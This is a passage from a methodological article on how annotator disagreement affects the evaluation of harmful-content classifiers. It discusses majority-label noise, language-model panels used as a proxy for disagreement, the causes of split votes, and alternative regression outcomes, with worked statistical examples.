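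With only three coders and two possible answers, the design is closer to an ordinary majority vote than it seems. Suppose two coders answer yes and one answers no. If a yes coder is held out, the other two disagree, so the text is contested and the held-out answer is the majority answer, as it is for every contested text. If the no coder is held out, the other two agree, so the text counts as clear even though the models have to match a lone dissenter's answer.

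Those dissenters lower the scores for clear texts, especially in the less reliable tasks, where the published agreement rates imply that the three coders split on about 37% of texts, compared with about 19% in the more reliable tasks. A rough correction suggests that when all three coders agreed, the models matched them 90–94% of the time in both groups of tasks. By the same correction, accuracy is 25–28 points lower on contested texts in both groups. The groups differ mainly in how many texts are contested, and much less in how well the models do on each kind.

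### How instructions change agreement

Annotators can disagree about a text because of their instructions as well as its wording. Nakamura and colleagues wrote a longer codebook, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, for the task of judging whether officials were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between humans and models also rose for most of the recent models, reaching between 0.54 and 0.64 for several, but Mistral 7B and another small model did worse with the longer instructions.

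The improvement may be exaggerated because the coders had written the new codebook and had already seen the texts once, and the comparison covered only one task. Still, a three-to-two vote under vague instructions is unlikely to mean the same as one under detailed instructions. An error regression that combines datasets with different codebooks should let the effect of agreement vary by dataset, for example with an interaction term.

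### Possible exceptions

Alajmi and Pergola's debate system, which did so well on the disputed backhanded compliments in EDOS, comes closest to an exception. But experts had settled those labels, so the system didn't have to match a narrow majority of annotators. It also used non-frontier Llama models.

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, compared questions that people tend to agree on, such as whether a TikTok post is political, with questions they tend to dispute, such as whether it is intolerant. Larger open models tended to do best on the questions people agree on. On the disputed questions, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 usually predicted the share of annotators who said yes better than the 27-billion-parameter version did. The study can't show whether the fall in accuracy on contested messages disappears, because it used different measures for the two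 kinds of question and did not separate clear from contested posts within a question.

The figures above for accuracy by agreement level on harmful content come from BERT, the OffensEval entries and GPT-4o, which have all been superseded. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the drop in accuracy on contested messages has been shown only on political texts. It probably occurs on hateful or sexist messages too, but its size there is unknown.

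### Model disagreement as a substitute

Many datasets contain only one label per message, so annotator agreement can't be calculated. Collecting more labels from people is expensive, but running several language models over the messages is cheap. If the models disagreed with each other on the same messages that divide human annotators, their disagreement could stand in for the missing measure.

To some extent, the models disagree on the same texts as the human coders. For each text, Nakamura and colleagues calculated 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answered yes. The result is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts that the human coders agreed on and 0.250 on texts that divided them. In the less reliable tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. But a value of 0.25 corresponds to a vote of about eleven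 to two, so the models mostly agreed with one another even on texts that divided the humans.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested the idea on 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which keeps every annotator's ratings. They used five prompts to make GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, focus on harm prevention, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each of these five "agents" decided whether to keep or remove each comment and explained why.

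Human annotators tended to disagree more when the agents' votes were more evenly split (correlation 0.34). Wawer and Chudziak raised the correlation to 0.41 (interval 0.36 to 0.46) by also measuring how similar the agents' explanations were. The combined measure was also better at identifying the most disputed quarter of the comments, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.66 for the votes alone. Human disagreement was highest on comments where the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions.

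Both signals are weak. Correlations of 0.34 and 0.41 mean that the agents' votes account for about 12% and 17% of the variation in human disagreement. The F1 for picking out the most disputed quarter was 0.59 with the combined signal, while a program that selected every comment would score 0.40. The F1 fell to 0.50 when the five prompts were identical. With different prompts, fewer than four of the five agents agreed on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so disagreement was too common to do much to identify the contested ones.

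In an older study by Leonardelli and colleagues, classifiers and crowdworkers split on the same tweets less often than the reported correlation suggests. The study reports a correlation of 0.51 between the votes of five BERT classifiers and those of the crowdworkers. The published counts give the same figure when the votes are placed on a six-step scale from unanimously harmless to unanimously offensive. On such a scale, the correlation is high whenever classifiers and people lean towards the same label, whether or not they split on the same tweets. When only the size of the majority is compared, regardless of label, the same counts give a correlation of 0.16. The crowdworkers were unanimous on 53% of the tweets on which the classifiers were unanimous, and on 35% of those on which the classifiers split three to two.

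Models can also agree on messages that divide human annotators. The three copies of GPT-4o were unanimous on 143 comments, but the Korean annotators had split on 38 of them. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave three people and three frontier models the same long definitions and had them label 392 conversations. For nonviolent crime, the people split on 30% of the conversations and the models on 8%. For harassment, the rates were 4.3% and 3.8%, a difference of about two conversations. The gap between the human and model rates therefore varies a lot by category, and an analyst can't correct for it with a single factor.

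A single model's confidence is also an unreliable sign of annotator disagreement. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which four small open models chose a label that no annotator had chosen. The models tended to be less certain when the annotators disagreed more, but this relationship was consistently weak on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset.

### What a weak substitute does to the regression

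A substitute that correlates only weakly with annotator agreement can't do its job in an error regression. In the worked example with 400 constructed sexist messages, civil phrasing had an odds ratio of 2.7 before adjusting for agreement and 1 afterwards. Suppose the analyst has no votes and records instead whether a panel of models disagreed. The panel disagrees on two thirds of the low-agreement messages and one third of the high-agreement ones, a correlation of 0.33. The same 100 errors are then distributed like this:

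| | Models disagreed | Models agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 44 errors in 120 (37%) | 24 errors in 80 (30%) |
| Uncivil | 16 errors in 80 (20%) | 16 errors in 120 (13%) |

Adjusting for the models' disagreement lowers the odds ratio for civil phrasing only from 2.7 to about 2.5. Low annotator agreement multiplies the odds of an error by 6, but the odds ratio for the models' disagreement is about 1.45. The analyst would therefore wrongly conclude both that civil messages are harder to classify at every level of annotator agreement and that agreement matters little.

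The opposite mistake is possible if the panel includes the classifier under study. When three models split two to one over a yes-or-no label, at least one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate on such messages is at least a third. Disagreement would then predict errors even if it were unrelated to how people voted. The panel should therefore consist of other models, preferably from different companies. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that labels varied much more between models from different companies than between models from the same one, and that prompting a model to imitate individual experts produced little variation.

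A panel of models is better used to decide where to collect human votes. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people assess a random subset of the texts and using the results to correct the models' figures. For example, if models disagree on 20% of 10,000 messages and on 20% of a random 500, but people split on 30% of those 500, the corrected estimate is that 30% of all the messages are contested. The correction doesn't identify which of the other 9,500 messages divide people. To estimate the agreement coefficient, the analyst can fit the regression to the 500 messages with human votes. If too few of these are contested, the analyst can collect votes on additional messages where the models disagree, but has to give those messages less weight because the models' disagreement made them more likely to be chosen.

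## When the majority label is itself uncertain

The reference label comes from a handful of annotators, and on a contested message a different handful might have voted the other way. Even a classifier that always predicted what most people think would therefore be less accurate on contested messages. Part of the agreement effect in an error regression comes from the labels, not the classifier.

### The score of an ideal classifier

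Suppose that 60% of people would call a message sexist, and that an ideal classifier always gives the majority view of the whole population, here "sexist". Five annotators drawn at random produce the same label if at least three of them say "sexist":

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five such votes. The ideal classifier matches the reference label 68.3% of the time and counts as wrong 31.7% of the time. If 90% of people would call the message sexist, the error rate falls to 0.9%.

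Adding annotators makes the majority label more reliable, but only slowly. With 25 annotators, the majority label for the 60% message would still be wrong about 15% of the time. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) examines whether a message's text alone can predict how much its ratings will vary, so that researchers can send the controversial messages to more annotators.

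Now suppose that half of all messages divide people 60 to 40 and the other half 90 to 10. The ideal classifier's errors depend on the vote like this:

| Annotators agreeing (of 5) | Share of messages | Ideal classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 33% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 36% |

The first dissenting annotator multiplies the odds of an error by 8.6 and the second by 4.3. For the best BERT classifier that Leonardelli and colleagues trained, the factors were about 1.9 and 2.5. Annotator agreement can therefore have a larger effect on the odds of error for a good classifier than for a poor one, because the good classifier makes so few errors on clear messages. A large agreement coefficient does not prove that a classifier performs badly on contested messages.

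The vote is also a rough estimate of how people divide. In this example, 12% of the three-to-two votes are on messages that split people 90 to 10, and 13% of the unanimous votes are on messages that split them 60 to 40. If we assume nothing about the mix of messages, a three-to-two vote gives a 95% interval of 15% to 95% for the share of people who would choose the majority label. Even for a unanimous vote, the interval starts at 48%.

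### Estimating stable opinions from noisy votes

Some votes are slips that the annotator would not repeat. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to remove such votes and then measured how often a classifier agrees with the remaining opinions. They define an annotator's primary label as the one the annotator would choose most often if they judged the same message many times without remembering earlier answers.

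Their main case is a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, in which 4 to 10 annotators judged whether each comment was toxic. Some annotators saw the same comment twice, usually as an attention check, which produced 100,696 repeat ratings. Let f be the probability that a vote differs from the annotator's primary label. A person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is such a flip, so the rate of self-disagreement is

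r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues calculated r separately for comments with different levels of disagreement. When 55–60% of a comment's votes were "toxic", annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 0.177.

The next step corrects the vote. If p is the observed share of "toxic" votes, the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic" is

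p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, this is 0.423 / 0.647, or about 65%. (The paper gives 54% toxic and 28% non-toxic because it counts the remaining 18% of votes as flips. Without them, the split is also about 65 to 35.) The correction only moves the vote from 60–40 to 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains.

Finally, Gordon and colleagues drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and compared each label with the outputs of two classifiers, a neural network trained on the Jigsaw data and a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label.

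| Classifier | Compared with | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect majority predictor | Majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect majority predictor | Primary labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Neural network | Majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Neural network | Primary labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

The abstract reports a correction from 0.95 to 0.73, but the two figures come from different classifiers. The 0.95 is the best published model's score on majority labels, and the 0.73 is the corrected score of the perfect majority predictor. A fair comparison uses a single real classifier, whose score drops from 0.973 to 0.726 after correction.

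The network's precision hardly changes, while its recall falls by a third of a point. Many people who find a comment toxic are outvoted, so a classifier that follows the majority contradicts their judgment. Even a perfect majority predictor misses 51% of the individual "toxic" opinions. No yes-or-no output can match both sides when people disagree, so this loss is weak evidence of how well a classifier interprets comments.

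A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would have a higher AUC than the perfect predictor's 0.734. AUC depends on how a classifier ranks comments, and the perfect predictor returns only yes or no, so it ranks a comment that 55% of people find toxic equal to one that everybody finds toxic. Gordon and colleagues present the perfect predictor's scores as the highest any classifier could reach, which is too strong a claim for AUC.

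The size of the drop also depends on the estimate of f. A second method, which predicts each annotator's votes from those of similar annotators and needs no repeat ratings, gives the perfect predictor an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.697 without any correction for flips. Gordon and colleagues checked their procedure on 577 comments that some annotators had rated at least three times, using each annotator's most common answer as the truth. The correction closed 35.5% of the gap in AUC between the raw votes and those answers, and 27.4% of the gap in accuracy.

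The method changes little on a task with clear answers. When people judge which meaning of a word a sentence uses, the perfect majority predictor still scores 99.7% accuracy.

### Rereading a classifier's errors

Another way to find bad labels is to reread the messages that a classifier got wrong. In *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, Botelho, Vidgen and Hale (2021) did this for a model that sorts tweets with images into hate, counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and none of these. Two trained annotators had labeled each tweet, and an expert had settled their disagreements.

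The model disagreed with the annotators' label on about 108 of 502 test tweets. Botelho and colleagues judged that the annotators were wrong in 25% of these cases (about 27 tweets), the model was wrong in 66% (about 71), and neither label was right in the remaining 9% (about 10). The share of annotator errors is close to the 24% that the EDOS organizers found.

Correcting the 27 labels would raise the model's accuracy from 78.5% to 83.9%. However, rereading only the errors can never lower a model's accuracy. Some of the 394 tweets counted as correct may also have bad labels, which the model matched because it had learned the annotators' mistakes. The paper also doesn't mention hiding from the readers which label came from the model. A fairer test would mix errors with correct outputs and hide each label's source.

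The model's F1 was 0.845 on tweets where the two annotators had agreed and 0.692 on the 230 tweets where they had not. The published review of the model's errors doesn't separate these two groups. If all 27 bad labels were among the 230 contested tweets, they would account for roughly 12 of the 15 points between the two scores. If they were spread more evenly, they would explain much less of the gap.

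### Annotators who highlight the same words

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that annotators mostly read the disputed posts in HateXplain correctly but judged them differently. Three annotators labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. For 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), the annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. If they had picked labels at random, this would have happened for 25% of the disputed posts.

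For these posts, Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one highlighted. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference well within the range expected by chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that inattentive misreading doesn't fit the data.

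On each of these posts, two annotators chose one label and the third chose the other. If the third had skimmed the post and missed its point, that person's highlights should match the other two sets less well than those two match each other. They don't, which is some evidence that the disagreement didn't come from careless reading.

But annotators can be careless about the label without misreading the text. In a short post with one slur, a hurried annotator can highlight the slur like everyone else, then pick "hateful" or "offensive" without thinking about the difference. A tired annotator whose threshold between the two labels shifts during the day could also produce matching highlights with different labels. So could two attentive annotators who guessed differently about how the guidelines separate the labels. Matching highlights are therefore evidence against careless reading, but not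 against careless labelling, and they can't distinguish a difference of values from an unclear definition. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that a single misreading could cause a two-to-one split.

### Four readings of a split vote

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers about what goes wrong in annotation. Four of the causes they describe can split a vote: annotators make errors, the message lacks necessary information, the instructions are unclear, or the answer depends on personal values. (Their fifth cause is the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI model in a survey of human preferences.)

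In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) counted the causes of annotator disagreement. A linguist read 1,518 tweets from the dataset of Leonardelli and colleagues on which annotators had split three to two, and recorded the most likely cause of each split.

| Most likely cause | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity, such as political views or tolerance of swearing | 996 | 66% |
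| Ambiguous language, such as sarcasm or metaphor | 302 | 20% |
| Missing information | 218 | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | 2 | 0.1% |

These figures probably understate carelessness, because the linguist could call a vote sloppy only if it was plainly wrong. A careless vote on a difficult tweet went into another row. The figures may also overstate differences of values, because Sandri and colleagues treated a divisive topic as partial evidence of personal bias, and all the topics in this dataset are divisive. The linguist also analyzed tweets with four-to-one votes, and found more than one cause of disagreement in about 40% of all the tweets analyzed. A second linguist, who checked a sample of 200, agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.59).

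Carelessness deserves more credit than two tweets in 1,518, because occasional slips produce many split votes. In the Jigsaw data, the average flip rate is 12.2%. If five annotators held the same opinion of every message and each slipped at that rate, the share of three-to-two votes would be

10 × 0.878² × 0.122² = 0.115

or 11.5%, with no real disagreement at all. Leonardelli and colleagues' estimate for ordinary tweets is about 12%. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. However, people flip more often on contested comments than on clear ones, which suggests that the comments cause some of the flips. A person who is torn between two answers may give a different one each time without being careless.

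Missing context is most plausible as a cause of disagreement when a message's meaning depends on who wrote it or on an earlier message. Annotators usually see a single message without its thread, such as a tweet in Sandri and colleagues' sample that reads "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:". Botelho and colleagues' annotators initially agreed on 69% of the tweets in the "none" category, 29% of the hateful ones, 15% of counter-speech and 14% of reclaimed slurs. The researchers attribute the low figures mainly to missing context. The annotators all had at least four weeks of training, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

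The best evidence that unclear definitions cause some disagreement is that agreement can rise when only the instructions change, as it did with the longer codebook in Nakamura and colleagues' political task. Botelho and colleagues were surprised to find higher agreement on implicit hate than on explicit hate, and suggest that their codebook may have explained implicit hate more fully. In HateXplain, the label "offensive" lies between "normal" and "hateful", so annotators can dispute its boundary with either one, and they disagreed on 68% of the posts with this label. However, Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement.

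If annotators disagree because their values differ, their labels should vary with their backgrounds and experience, and sometimes they do. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared agreement between annotators from different English-speaking countries with agreement between random groups of the same annotators. Average agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for 100,000 random regroupings, a gap that would be rare if nationality made no difference. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, found some disagreement on 85% of comments, and people's own experience of harassment influenced what they considered toxic. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, proposes the term "human label variation" for cases where more than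 one label is plausible, and argues that researchers should keep all the labels.

### Data that would separate the readings

The analyst can't tell from the votes alone which reading is right, because all four can produce the same three-to-two split. Each reading implies a different result if the analyst collects more evidence.

| Reading | Extra data | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
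| Carelessness | The same annotators rate the message again | One person's answers differ about as often as two people's |
| Missing context | Annotators see the thread or learn who wrote the message | The votes converge |
| Unclear definition | New annotators use a revised codebook | The votes converge |
| Different values | Annotators' backgrounds and beliefs | Answers are stable over time but differ between groups |

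The Jigsaw data allow a rough version of the first test. On a comment with a 60–40 vote, two randomly chosen annotators give different answers 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If everyone answered at random with the same 60% chance of saying "toxic", one person's two answers to the comment would also differ 48% of the time. The actual rate for one person was 29%. People therefore hold lasting opinions that differ from one another's, but they are far from consistent. The 29% could be higher without the effect of memory, since annotators who recognize a comment may repeat their earlier answer.

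Few datasets record the same person rating the same item more than once. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such repeat ratings, among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking annotators' self-consistency and states that no earlier hate speech dataset was known to have done so. Researchers also haven't agreed how long to wait before asking again. A stable answer doesn't prove that an annotator's values differ from the majority's, because someone who reads a vague definition in an unusual way will probably read it the same way the second time.

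The codebook test has a similar weakness. New instructions can make votes converge either by clarifying a definition or by requiring annotators to set their own values aside. Asking annotators for their personal opinion as well as the codebook label would help, because if the labels converge and the opinions don't, the annotators' values still differ.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to separate careless votes from differences between groups. It assumes one true label per message for each group of annotators, whereas older statistical models, such as MACE, assume one true label per message and treat every departure from it as an error. In NUTMEG, an annotator either gives the group's label or, with a probability that varies from person to person, gives a label unrelated to the message. The model estimates the group labels and each annotator's reliability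 together. It tends to estimate a different label for a group when several of its members dissent on the same message, and it estimates low reliability for an annotator who often departs from the rest of the group.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated votes, where they knew the truth. They simulated 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and gave each of 500 messages five votes. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which tends to score principled dissent as poor work. The minority's labels were harder to recover than the majority's. With five random annotators per message, about a third of messages receive no vote from a 20% minority (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

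On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes or on all the raw votes. For offensiveness, which is closer to sexism and hate, the difference was not significant. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the annotators' demographic groups did not differ systematically in what they found offensive.

The offensiveness result also points to a limit of NUTMEG, which assumes that everyone in a group shares one opinion. A woman who sincerely disagrees with most other women therefore looks careless. The model also has no separate category for votes that split because of missing context or an unclear definition. It is useful for separating group differences from all other disagreement, but that covers only one of the four readings.

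A second panel of people can also show how much error to expect on a task. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two new annotators label a sample using the same instructions as a language model. If the people's error rate against the reference labels is h and the model's is m, the method attributes a share h / (h + m) of the model's errors to the task and the rest to the model. With h at 20% and m at 40%, it attributes a third of the model's errors, or 13 percentage points, to the task. This formula is a convention, and when people and the model err equally often, it attributes half of the model's errors to the model even if people make exactly the same errors. Checking whether both err on the same messages would be more informative. Xu and colleagues tested the method on educational texts rated on ordered scales, so its value for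 harmful content is unknown.

The reason annotators disagree matters for an error regression because classifier performance varies with it. Sandri and colleagues tested a BERT model trained on clearer tweets and measured an F1 of 0.76 on tweets disputed over swearing, 0.65 on those disputed over personal views and 0.53 on false statements meant ironically. Among the tweets disputed over swearing, F1 was 0.89 for offensive tweets and 0.40 for inoffensive ones. A regression with a single coefficient for agreement averages over these differences.

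### Outcomes other than right or wrong

An analyst who doesn't trust the majority label can change the outcome of the regression. The simplest alternative is to compare the classifier's score with the share of annotators who chose the harmful label. If three of five annotators call a message sexist, the share is 0.6, and three possible scores compare as follows:

| Classifier's score | Right or wrong at a threshold of 0.5 | Squared distance from 0.6 |
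|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 0.1225 |
| 0.55 | right | 0.0025 |
| 0.45 | wrong | 0.0225 |

The "wrong" score of 0.45 is closer to the annotators' vote than the "right" score of 0.95. The squared distance between the score and the vote can be used as the outcome of an ordinary linear regression. This makes sense only if the score is meant to predict how many people would object, and many classifiers' scores are not meant to do that.

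Scoring against the share doesn't remove the noise from a small panel. If a share p of all people would call the message sexist, the expected squared distance for a classifier that outputs q is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

where n is the number of annotators. A classifier that always outputs the true share still has an expected squared distance of 0.048 on messages that divide people 60 to 40, and 0.018 on those that divide them 90 to 10. An analyst can estimate this noise as s(1 − s)/(n − 1), where s is the observed share, and subtract it. The correction is right on average for groups of messages that share a content category, phrasing or source. It fails for groups defined by the vote itself, because sorting messages by their votes also sorts them by the noise.

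Gordon and colleagues object that closely matching the shares of annotators who chose each label doesn't show how well a classifier will perform in use, since a platform has to either remove a comment or leave it up. Their comparison with individual opinions suggests a second outcome for the regression, which is whether the classifier's label matches a particular annotator's. Each message then has five rows, one per annotator, instead of one. A three-to-two vote gives three matches and two mismatches if the classifier agrees with the majority, and the reverse if it doesn't. Including annotators' backgrounds as predictors can show whose judgments the classifier tends to match. The standard errors have to account for the same messages and annotators appearing in multiple rows.

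A classifier can also predict individual annotators' ratings. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes earlier models that predict every annotator's rating, combine the predictions into a majority vote and use their spread to measure uncertainty. Muhumuza and colleagues' model of this kind was no more accurate on disputed posts than the BERT trained on majority labels, but it was less confident when it was wrong. On posts split between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence in wrong answers was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the BERT. A moderator could use that lower confidence to decide which posts need a human reviewer.

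Item response models, which come from educational testing, take account of who happened to be on the panel. In the simplest version, the probability p that an annotator calls a message sexist depends on the message's severity, a, and the annotator's threshold, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − t

For a message with a severity of 0.4, an annotator with a threshold of −1 says "sexist" 80% of the time, one with a threshold of 0 says it 60% of the time, and one with a threshold of 1 says it 35% of the time. Three "sexist" votes from people with high thresholds are therefore stronger evidence than three from people who object easily. The analyst can replace the majority label with the estimated severity, or measure how contested a message is by how far its estimated severity is from the average threshold.

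Estimating the thresholds requires each annotator to rate many messages, with enough overlap between annotators to compare them. The simple model also assumes that annotators would all rank the messages in the same order and differ only in their thresholds. If some annotators consider insults worse than polite stereotypes and others think the opposite, no single severity score can describe both groups.
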